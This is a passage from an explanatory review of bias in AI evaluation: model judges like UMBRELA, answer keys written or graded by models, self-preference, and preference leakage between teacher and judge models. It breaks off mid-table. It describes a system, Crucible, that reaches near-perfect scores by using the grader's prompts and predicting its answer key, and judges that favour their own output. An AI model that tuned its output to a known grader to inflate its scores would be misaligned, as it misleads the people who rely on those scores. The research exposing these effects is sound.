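Among the top 60 runs, the share of pairs on which the two keys disagreed rose from 8% to 18%. Among the top five, the keys disagreed on seven of the ten pairs (a tau of −0.40), though five runs are too few to support much of a conclusion. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 existed before the re-ranking.

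The scores are stronger evidence. After re-ranking, twelve runs had an NDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, which would suggest that they had almost no room for improvement, but the same runs scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades. When a run sorts its passages by UMBRELA's grades and is then scored with them, every mistake in those grades counts in its favour, and it can lose marks only for relevant passages that it failed to find.

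Some of the drop in tau may come from the runs becoming more alike. Re-ranking puts the passages that different runs share into nearly the same order, and similar runs are harder to rank reliably with any key. Clarke and Dietz didn't separate this effect from bias, but it can't explain why the same runs score above 0.95 with one key and about 0.70 with the other.

Re-ranking also consistently improved the runs' scores by human grades, so the search results did get better even as UMBRELA stopped being a reliable way to measure them. The same would happen in the refund example if a classifier that is right on 70% of tickets switched to the answers of a labeller that is right on 80%. Its true accuracy would rise by 10 points, but its accuracy measured against the labeller's answers would rise to 100%.

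The simulation is an extreme case, because every run received exactly the grades later used to score it. A real team would have had to run the model itself and would have got slightly different grades. But UMBRELA was public, so any team could have produced similar ones. Dietz and colleagues, who repeated the simulation, recommend that developers build judges like UMBRELA into their search systems, and that evaluators avoid grading those systems with the same judge or a closely related one.

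### Answer keys that a system can guess

One way to limit the model's influence is to have people write the answer key and use a model only to check outputs against it. Some TREC tracks do this for long reports with citations. Assessors write short questions and answers, called nuggets, that cover the facts a good report should contain. A model then checks which nuggets each report includes and whether its citations support its claims.

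In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a system could gain by knowing or guessing parts of such an evaluation. Their system, Crucible, writes its own list of nuggets for a request, finds documents, extracts sentences that answer the nuggets, and assembles them into a report. They tested it on 19 requests from TREC 2024. Assessors had written 10 to 20 nuggets for a typical request without help from a model. The grader, Auto-ARGUE, ran on Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that Crucible used.

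First, the researchers gave Crucible the grader's prompts so it could discard sentences the grader was likely to reject. Checking citations this way raised the share the grader accepted by 18–20%. Next, they replaced Crucible's own nuggets with the assessors' list, to simulate a system that predicts the answer key perfectly. The share of nuggets covered rose by 44–59%. With both the prompts and the list, Crucible scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four of the grader's measures.

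A system that has the answer key should get nearly full marks, so the high scores don't show whether the reports improved. The researchers compared two reports on one request, one written with inside knowledge and one without, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. One of them found the citations more trustworthy in the report written using the grader's prompts.

Crucible also predicted part of the key without access to it. For a request about lawsuits against the chemical company Bayer, it generated one of the assessors' questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. The experiment didn't measure how much of a key a system can typically predict, so the scores of 0.97 to 0.99 are an upper limit. The risk is greater when a model drafts the nuggets and people only filter them, because another model may well produce the same draft.

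Early results from TREC 2025 suggest that checking citations with the grader's prompt can hide real differences. In a track that used Auto-ARGUE, this check raised Crucible's citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and every version that used it scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, people graded the citations, and the team's scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The two tracks had different tasks, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

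Circular scores have also appeared in real entries. Ten of the 59 runs in a TREC 2025 report-writing track used Crucible with Llama. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models write the nuggets for that track and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human nuggets. The Crucible runs scored much higher than the rest when Llama wrote the nuggets, and tau was only 0.32. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, no such group stood out, and tau was 0.73.

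Li and colleagues mainly blame the shared model, and they expect that Claude's nuggets would inflate the scores of a Crucible that ran on Claude. But Claude's nuggets were also better suited to the person making each request, so the shared model wasn't the only difference. Auto-ARGUE did the scoring in these comparisons. The rankings from Claude's and Llama's nuggets agreed equally well with a ranking for which people had written the nuggets and checked the reports, with a tau of 0.505 for each. Claude's agreed better only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, by 0.38 to 0.29.

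### Judges validated on old systems

Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA on runs that mostly did not contain a model judge. In 2026, Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argued that results like theirs expire, through a process she calls a co-adaptation spiral:

1. Researchers compare a judge with human assessors on existing systems and find that they agree.
2. Developers build the judge into new systems, because it improves the results by human standards.
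3. The new systems share the judge's mistakes, so its scores no longer track human judgment.
4. Researchers and companies still trust the judge because of the original comparison, and may adopt worse systems as a result.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Combining several judges, varying their prompts or hiding their labels helps only for a while, because developers can build the same methods into their systems. Dietz argues that human judgment is different because developers can't build it into a system in the same way. They can train a model on past human grades, but they can't ask the assessors about new queries before the test.

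Dietz doesn't reject model judges. She sets four conditions for using one:

- The judge must be independent of the systems it scores.
- It should answer narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall verdict.
- The evaluation should rest on material from people that a model can't guess.
- Evaluators should collect fresh human judgments on current systems in every round.

Evaluators control the last three, but whether a judge is independent also depends on what developers have put into their systems. Dietz concedes that people are finding it harder to write material that a model can't guess.

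The argument is a prediction, and the evidence for it is still limited. The simulation shows that the third step can happen, and the ten Crucible runs show that developers have begun to build grading methods into their systems. Dietz gives no measurements showing that the same judge agrees less with people from year to year.

### The case for model judges

Supporters of model judges point out that people can grade only a limited number of queries. NIST's assessors graded 27 queries without help, while UMBRELA graded all 301. Grading more queries reduces the noise that makes leading systems hard to rank, but doesn't remove a bias shared by all the grades.

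Human answer keys also go out of date. Assessors grade only passages that the systems of the time had found, so a new kind of search system may return many ungraded passages. Evaluators usually count these as irrelevant, which can make a better system look worse. A model can grade these passages at any time. For a TREC 2025 track on judging whether news is trustworthy, *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) provides an automatic judge so that researchers can score later systems on the same scale as the original entries. Dietz's objection applies to this use, because nobody has checked the judge on those later systems.

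Another argument is that human grades are a poor standard. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied whether the passages that systems cited supported their answers. They had an independent person re-examine 537 randomly chosen pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (Cohen's kappa of 0.27) than with the original human assessor (0.07), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are low, and one extra reader can't settle who was right, but the result weakens the assumption that the model is wrong when it disagrees with the assessor.

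*NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian legal texts, found that a model judge could be used to compare systems on NDCG and on how high the first relevant document appears, but was inadequate for measures that only count the relevant documents in the top ten. The study suggests that when a project can afford only one human annotator, a model may provide a stable basis for ranking systems on the first two measures.

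The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Upadhyay and colleagues limit their claim to average scores in competitions like TREC, and Dietz accepts a language model as judge if researchers have recently checked it against people on similar systems. They differ mainly on how long such a check remains valid. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that human assessors still graded relevance in 2025, and that a new task invited teams to submit automatic relevance grades.

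### When people check a model's labels

A common compromise is to let a model label the cases and have people correct its mistakes. Upadhyay and colleagues tried two versions of this at TREC 2024. In both, UMBRELA removed the passages that it graded 0, and assessors judged the rest. Assessors in the first version didn't see UMBRELA's grades, while those in the second saw them and could change them. Both versions cut the number of passages that people had to read by about 40%.

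The study found no obvious benefit from the human work, since UMBRELA's ranking of the runs seemed to match the fully human one as well as either hybrid did. But people had graded different queries under each procedure, which makes small differences hard to detect. The hybrids also share some of UMBRELA's errors, because assessors never see a relevant passage that UMBRELA wrongly grades 0.

Seeing UMBRELA's grades seems to have influenced the assessors too. The average per-query tau between UMBRELA's scores and the human ones was 0.55 when people worked alone, 0.62 when UMBRELA only removed passages, and 0.72 when they also saw its grades. Even when they saw the grades, the assessors gave a 0 to about 24% of the passages that UMBRELA had considered at least related to the query, compared with 28% when the grades were hidden.

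Thakur and colleagues found a larger difference when assessors checked whether citations supported an answer. They gave the same label as GPT-4o in 56% of cases when they worked from scratch, and in 72% when they saw its label first. These figures also come from different queries, so easier cases could explain some of the increase.

Psychologists call this tendency anchoring, and it affected test sets long before modern language models. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied it in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, using parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Researchers often built answer keys for these programs by having people correct a parser's output. Berzak and colleagues made three keys for the same 360 sentences. For one, a person analysed each sentence and another person corrected the result. For the other two, people corrected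 the output of a parser, Turbo for one key and RBG for the other. The correctors didn't know whether a person or a parser had produced the draft.

The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser identified both the right grammatical link and the right type of link.

| Source of the draft | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo | 89.2 | 84.9 |
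| RBG | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human key, but each beat the other by 3 to 4 points on the key made from its own output. Each also scored higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human key, because the parsers share some errors. Drafting the key with a different parser from the one being tested therefore reduced the inflation but did not eliminate it.

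A higher score could be fair if the parsers had helped people notice things they would otherwise have missed. To check this, the researchers had other annotators compare the keys wherever they differed, without knowing which was which. These annotators preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of cases. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases where a corrector had approved an analysis that only one parser produced. Where both parsers had agreed on the analysis, the human version had little or no advantage.

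The annotators were five students with two months of training and several months of experience, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the result. A more recent experiment found a much larger effect among less specialised workers on a more subjective task. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people online to label the themes in quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston. The main experiment used 200 quotations from New York about community resources and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without help, and others saw suggestions from a language model.

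GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Each model's labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the human labels differed. People accepted the suggestions at similar rates whether or not they were told that AI had made them.

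The suggestions didn't save time either. People averaged 54 seconds per quotation when they worked alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although they spent some of that time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw the suggestions also felt more confident in their work. They agreed with one another more often because all five people who labelled a quotation had seen the same suggestions. Researchers normally take such agreement as a sign of reliable labels.

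Seeing GPT-4's suggestions also changed what people's labels appeared to show about the community. People who worked alone found "basing decisions on data" given as a reason for vaccination decisions in 4 of the 200 quotations, while a group that saw the suggestions found it in 19. The labels are too subjective for anyone to prove that the first group was right, but a developer who wants to know whether GPT-4 labels quotations as people do needs labels from people who haven't seen its answers.

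When reviewers have to see a model's labels, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some wrong ones and rewarding reviewers who catch them. If reviewers approve the planted errors, the evaluator knows they have stopped checking carefully. This measures how carefully reviewers check, but it doesn't make the remaining labels independent of the model.

Even when people grade the passages, a model can draft the criteria they use. At TREC 2025, assessors graded each passage by how many parts of a query it covered. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models had written the list of parts, and people had reviewed it and edited it where they thought necessary.

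## Translation tests written by the models they test

People wrote the problems in GSM8K, and Bing users typed the queries for TREC. Where no test exists, developers can ask a language model to write one. An obvious use is testing translation to and from smaller languages, because few people are available to write or grade the tests. But the model being tested may then have written and graded the test itself.

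Researchers measured how much this helps a model by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts, translate them and grade the translations. The revised version of their 2025 study covers translation into and out of English for Bemba, which is spoken mainly in Zambia, and Aymara, which is spoken in the Andes.

### Each model ranks itself first

Each model wrote 200 texts for each of the four directions. To keep the texts varied, each prompt specified a topic, style and length, such as a formal text on public health. All three models then translated every text, and the model that wrote it graded the translations from 1 to 6. The researchers converted the grades to ranks, and the table gives the average ranks for translation from Bemba into English, where 1 is best. Translations with the same grade appear to share the better rank, since each column adds up to less than 6.

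| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Each model came first on its own test. The researchers define self-bias as follows:

self-bias = a model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other two models' tests

A negative self-bias means that the model did better on its own test than on the others. Claude's rank was 1.17 on its own test and averaged (1.64 + 1.93) / 2 = 1.79 on the others, so its self-bias was −0.62, a large difference on a scale from 1 to 3.

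Self-bias was significant for all three models when they translated into English from either language. In the other direction, where the models wrote the source texts in English, self-bias stayed within 0.15 of zero and had no consistent sign.

### Writing the test and grading it

The researchers isolated the effect of writing the texts by replacing the model graders with MetricX-QE, a separate program that estimates translation quality. They isolated the effect of grading by having the models grade translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, a public collection. The table gives the self-bias for translation into English, averaged over Bemba and Aymara.

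| What the model did besides translating | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Graded the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.38 | −0.26 | −0.62 |

Grading had the larger effect for every model, and the effect of writing was not significant for Claude. (Judges may favour their own output because its style is familiar to them.)

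The researchers say that the two effects compound. Gemini and Claude did have more self-bias when they did both jobs than when they did either one, but GPT-4.1 had less when it did both than when it only graded. In the study's first version, two of the three models had less self-bias when they did both than when they only graded. The comparison is weak because the models graded human texts in one condition and their own texts in the other, and the researchers acknowledge in the revised version that the two are not directly comparable. A better check would keep the texts the same and change only the grader.

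### Why a model's own texts suit it

The researchers' prompts may be part of the reason. In one, they asked for a text together with a reference translation. A model that has to supply both can easily end up writing only what it can already translate. In another, they asked for the text alone, which removes that incentive but still lets the model choose the words.

The researchers put more weight on style. A model that knows a language poorly reuses a few patterns, so its texts come out alike despite the varied topics. One measure of this was the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The average ratios of any two models differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations for English texts, but by 0.7 to 1.5 for Bemba and Aymara texts. Each model's texts therefore had recognisable patterns, which that model may have translated better than other models did.

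Some texts broke down altogether. In one Aymara text, Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. Breakdowns like this affected 89 of Gemini's 400 Bemba and Aymara texts, 23 of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. The researchers report that Gemini was better than the other models at repairing its own broken texts while translating them. Their percentages work out to 12 repaired texts for Gemini, 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude, so these repairs can explain only a small part of Gemini's advantage.

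If uniform texts cause self-bias, more varied texts should reduce it. The researchers generated four times as many texts as they needed and picked those whose short sequences of letters overlapped least. They compared these with the texts that overlapped most and with a random selection.

| Texts used | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the texts: most alike | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
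| Model wrote the texts: random | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Model wrote the texts: most varied | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Model also graded: most alike | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| Model also graded: random | −0.34 | −0.26 | −0.62 |
| Model also graded: most varied | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

When the models only wrote the texts, all three had significantly less self-bias on the most varied texts than on the most similar ones, which is good evidence that uniformity matters. But nobody would choose the most similar texts, so a random selection is the more useful comparison for a developer. When the models also graded, using the most varied texts instead of a random selection reduced self-bias by 0.09 for Gemini and by almost nothing for the other two.

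The researchers also had the models write questions for a chatbot, answer them and grade the answers. They report that self-bias was close to zero in English and Korean and much stronger in Bemba and Aymara. Gemini fits this pattern, with a self-bias of −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba. But GPT-4.1's self-bias was about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba, so a model's weakness in a language can't fully explain the bias.

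### Other models' rankings as the truth

The formula treats the other two models' tests as the standard of quality, but those models have biases too. Suppose the true ranking of three translators is A, B, C, and that A and B grade fairly while C ranks itself first. A ranks itself 1, B ranks it 1 and C ranks it 2, so A's self-bias comes out as 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. B's also comes out as −0.5, so one biased model can make all three look biased.

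This may have happened to GPT-4.1 in the Bemba results. It ranked 1.18 on its own test and 1.21 on Gemini's, which is nearly the same. Its self-bias of −0.20 comes almost entirely from Claude's test, where it ranked 1.54, possibly because that test favoured Claude.

A fairer standard uses each test only to compare the two models that didn't write it. Gemini's test put GPT-4.1 ahead of Claude, GPT-4.1's put Gemini ahead of Claude, and Claude's put GPT-4.1 ahead of Gemini. Together, these results give a consistent order, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini second and Claude third. All three models came first on their own tests, but by this standard only GPT-4.1 should have.

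The researchers acknowledge that human rankings would be a better standard, but point out that self-bias persists when MetricX-QE grades the translations. They describe MetricX-QE as entirely outside the model families under test, although it comes from Google, which also makes Gemini. Even if it gave higher scores to Gemini's style, this would not necessarily create self-bias, because it grades Gemini's translations on all three tests. The check is useful, but it covers only the effect of writing the tests.

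A model-written test can still be useful for comparing other models. The researchers also used the three models' tests to compare three open models, Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3 32B, on translation involving Bemba. All three tests ranked Gemma first, Mistral second and Qwen third, with similar average ranks. The researchers recommend this use when the models being compared are much weaker than the one that writes the test.

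### Wrong answers in the key

A model's mistakes about what is correct enter a translation test through the grades the model gives, because translation has no answer key, and enter a test with fixed answers through the key. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write fixed-answer tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared these tests with the human-made standards MATH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

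Tests differ in difficulty, so each model's accuracy was divided by the average accuracy of a group of comparison models on the same test. Self-bias is this ratio on the model's own test minus the ratio on the human-made test, so here a positive figure indicates an advantage. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the comparison models get 60% right on average, 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

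Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the human-made test at a time:

- For language style, the model reworded the human questions, and the human answers stayed.
- For question domain (the choice of what to ask), the model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini reworded and answered them as a stand-in for people.
- For wrong labels, the human questions stayed, and the model supplied the answers.

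| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| All together, measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The three parts add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. Wrong labels account for 67% of the sum of the parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. This is the same problem as in the refund example, where the classifier and the labeller made the same mistakes. By o3-mini's count, about 12% of the answers in the model-written tests were wrong. The figures for question domain are less certain, because two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, come from the same company as o3-mini and may share some of its errors.

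Yuan and colleagues also prove that models in a group agree with their own labels, on average, at least as often as they agree with labels from the group. Suppose one model answers yes to a question 90% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. If each model labels the question and then answers it again, they agree with their own labels 82% and 52% of the time, or 67% on average. Each agrees with the other's labels only 42% of the time. The result doesn't hold for every model. If a model varies between two answers, it can agree less often with itself than with a model that always gives the more likely of the two.

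The human-made tests used as the standard were also flawed. Some models scored lower on nearly all the model-written tests, including their own, than on the human-made ones. A statistical check showed signs that these models, which in mathematics were QwQ-32B and a DeepSeek model, had trained on the human-made questions. Leaked questions raised their scores on the human-made test and so hid some of their self-bias.

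Both studies found that a model gains more from deciding what counts as correct than from writing the questions. They differ on style, which was the smallest of the three sources of self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' study. But that study covered mathematics and language understanding, where the models easily produced varied text, and the translation study also found little self-bias when the models wrote in English.

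### Mixing several authors

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove each source of self-bias separately. The models pooled their ideas for topics, reworded one another's questions and reconsidered their answers after seeing those of the other models. In mathematics, these steps together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests from several models into one test of the same size then lowered it to 0.022. Giving more weight to the tests that agreed best with the combined result lowered it to 0.014.

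| | Self-bias, one author | Self-bias, full method | Correlation with human test, one author | Correlation with human test, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.121 | 0.014 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Language understanding | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Common sense | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Mixing questions from several models reduces self-bias mostly by dilution. With three models, each wrote only a third of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033, and the measured figure was 0.031. With seven models it was 0.008, somewhat lower than the 0.014 that dilution predicts. Mixing can't correct a mistake that all the models make, because the wrong answer is then in every part of the answer key.

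The full method used about 30% more tokens. A developer who can't use several models to write a test could at least leave the model that wrote it out of the ranking. *RankJudge* (2026), a test of how well models judge conversations, shows why this is likely to help. GPT-5.5 generated the published version and ranked second of 21 models on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated a smaller version, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote neither version, came first both times.

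Not every test shows the effect. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify which versions of a program satisfy a given rule, and three model families each proposed 60 of its questions. No model did significantly better on its own family's questions. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on them, which could be chance, and Gemini scored 14 points lower (70% against 84%). With 60 questions from a model's own family and 120 from the others, the margin of error on such a difference is about 12 points, so the test would usually miss a self-bias of 6 points, as in the mathematics tests.

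### Tests filtered against a model

Taking part in making a test can also lower a model's score, as Gemini's low score on its own questions illustrates. This happens predictably when developers make a test harder by using models to remove easy questions. MMLU-Pro, for example, excludes questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model's own vote in such a panel can never raise its score, provided that the same answers are used for its vote and its score. Under MMLU-Pro's rule, the eighth model's vote matters only when exactly four of the other seven have answered correctly. If the eighth is also right, the question is removed because five models got it right, and the eighth loses credit for its correct answer. If the eighth is wrong, the question stays in the test and the model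 gets no credit for it.

Li measured the penalty by forming random panels from stored results. On MMLU, a member of an eight-model panel scored 6.5 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place on the panel. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the penalty was 4.1 points. Larger panels reduced the penalty to 1.0 point on MMLU with 64 models and 0.4 points on BigCodeBench with 96. When the members of an eight-model panel answered the programming tasks again in a different prompt format, they still lost 1.2 points, so the penalty did not come entirely from reusing the same answers.

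Stored MMLU results exist for five of the eight models in the real MMLU-Pro panel. On the original MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five did 1.7 points worse than other models of similar ability. Llama 2 13B lost the most, 5.4 points, and Yi-6B gained about 1 point. Four of the eight votes came from the Llama 2 family, and models that other developers had built from Llama 2 were also affected. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order on the full set was clearly reversed on the kept questions, and in every pair the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2. A later review also removed questions, so the panel may not be responsible for all of this.

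An earlier experiment shows how far filtering can disturb a ranking. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests against each of 18 models. When they evaluated a model on questions filtered against a separately trained copy of the same base model, it fell several places in almost every case and never rose. The order of the other models was unstable too. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and chance is about 33%. When scores are this close, a few questions can change the order. Filtering also favoured questions on which human labellers had disagreed, so some of the "hard" questions may have had doubtful answers.

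The same thing happens in translation if a model writes texts to make another model fail. Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an English text, look at the target model's translation and revise the text to make it harder, ten times. They kept the version that the target translated worst, as estimated by automatic graders on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average scores of three models on texts aimed at each of them.

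| Texts | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| Aimed at Gemma 3 | 55 | 69 | 67 |
| Aimed at Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66 | 59 | 66 |
| Aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65 | 67 | 57 |

The three models score about equally on ordinary texts, but each comes last by 7 to 12 points on texts that target it. Part of that gap is bad luck, because keeping the version on which the target scored lowest also favors versions that the graders happened to mark harshly. Luck had the opposite effect on the refund team's prompt, raising its score.

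Zouhar and colleagues also wrote texts aimed at these three models and Google Translate at once. The three models scored similarly on them, between 59 and 63, but OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not a target, scored 77. It led the best of the three by 13 points, compared with 2 points on ordinary texts.

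## Judges that score their own students

In the translation tests, models graded their own work. The connection is harder to see when a model grades a smaller one that learned from it. Developers often have a strong model, the teacher, write thousands of answers, then train a small model, the student, to imitate them. They then use a strong model to judge the student. If the judge is the teacher or a closely related model, the student may score well partly because it writes like the judge.

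Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this problem its name. It needs no leaked questions, and the judge never grades its own text. They studied three relations between teacher and judge:

- **Same model:** the teacher is also the judge.
- **Inheritance:** one of the two came from the other, through further training or through training on its output.
- **Same family:** the two are different versions or sizes from one line of models, such as GPT.

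### A score for preference leakage

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B served as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a copy of Mistral 7B and a copy of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions that had only been pretrained, because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's answers. They then compared the students in pairs on two public question sets, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805). For each pair, the two students' teachers judged the same answers.

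On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o picked its own Mistral student over Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini picked GPT-4o's student in 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of those two. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. When the two students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3 percentage points.

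| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Both judges evaluate the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a high score by itself. But the score measures only how far the judges disagree, and one biased judge is enough to raise it. To find out which judges were biased, the researchers had three people compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Compared with the human judgments, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

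A score near zero is ambiguous too, because GPT-4o and Llama may both have judged each other's students fairly, or they may have similar biases and favour the same student.

### What makes the leak larger or smaller

Li and colleagues first varied the relation between teacher and judge, and then the training method, for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The table gives the average score over the two sets of questions.

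| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, close versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |
| Same model, student learns from the teacher's choices | 5.2% |
| Same model, student only sees examples in its prompt | −2.7% |

In the inheritance condition, a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers became the teacher of a new Mistral student. The judge's habits passed through two rounds of training with little loss. A dataset written by a small open model may therefore expose the developer who downloads it to leakage from an undisclosed larger model.

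GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the judges for the older versions. The drop to 2.8% may mean that they are less closely related to the teachers, but they are also weaker judges. Noisier verdicts would move both judges' win rates closer to 50%, lowering the score even if the underlying preference had not changed.

The training method made a large difference. In the main experiment, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's text. In the version that scored 5.2%, it learned first from answers written by people and then from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, so it never had to copy the teacher's wording.

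The researchers also replaced part of the teacher's text with text by people or by a mixture of other models, varying the teacher's share of the data from 10% to 100%. The score rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which the leak disappeared.

There is much less evidence from public leaderboards. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than Chatbot Arena's human voters did. The Vicuna models had learned from GPT models, but three models are too few to separate the effect of leakage from other differences between the leaderboards.

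### Recognising a student's text

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than chance, so the leak may not depend on a judge knowing which answers its student wrote. The judges were right 41% to 53% of the time on single answers and 30% to 52% of the time on pairs. The students' answers did contain recognisable traces of their teachers, because a small text classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%.

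Those marks seem to be mostly style and layout. The researchers had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their content. Removing stylistic habits cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing the format cut it to 9.8%. Telling a judge to be impartial did not help.

Earlier work had pointed to recognition as the cause. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries in pairs. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. All three models also favoured their own summaries. This tendency, called self-preference, is the part of self-bias that comes from judging rather than from writing the test. Human readers preferred GPT-4's summaries in 57% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 and 63% with Llama 2, but GPT-4's preference for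 its own was considerably stronger.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90% with 500 training articles, and self-preference rose roughly in proportion. This pattern also held when they trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length of summaries. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers put false labels on the summaries.

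This is fair evidence that recognition can strengthen self-preference. Recognition can't be the whole cause, because the judges in the leakage experiments favoured their students without being able to identify them. A simpler explanation for both findings is that judges give higher marks to text that resembles what they would have written.

### How much self-preference is real

A model that prefers its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested judges on tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the stronger models' self-preference was justified because their answers were better. The preference was harmful when judges chose their own wrong answers, which they did most often on questions they could not solve.

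Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even most of those votes are not self-preference. A judge that can't solve a question is also bad at marking it, and may be close to guessing. If it votes for a wrong answer half the time whoever wrote it, earlier studies would still have counted every vote for its own wrong answer as favouritism. Their control works like this:

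1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's.
2. Record how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer over the rival's.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also loses to the rival, and record the same probability.
4. Count only the difference between the two as self-preference.

They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, using 16 models in all. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The third column is calculated from the other two.

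| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
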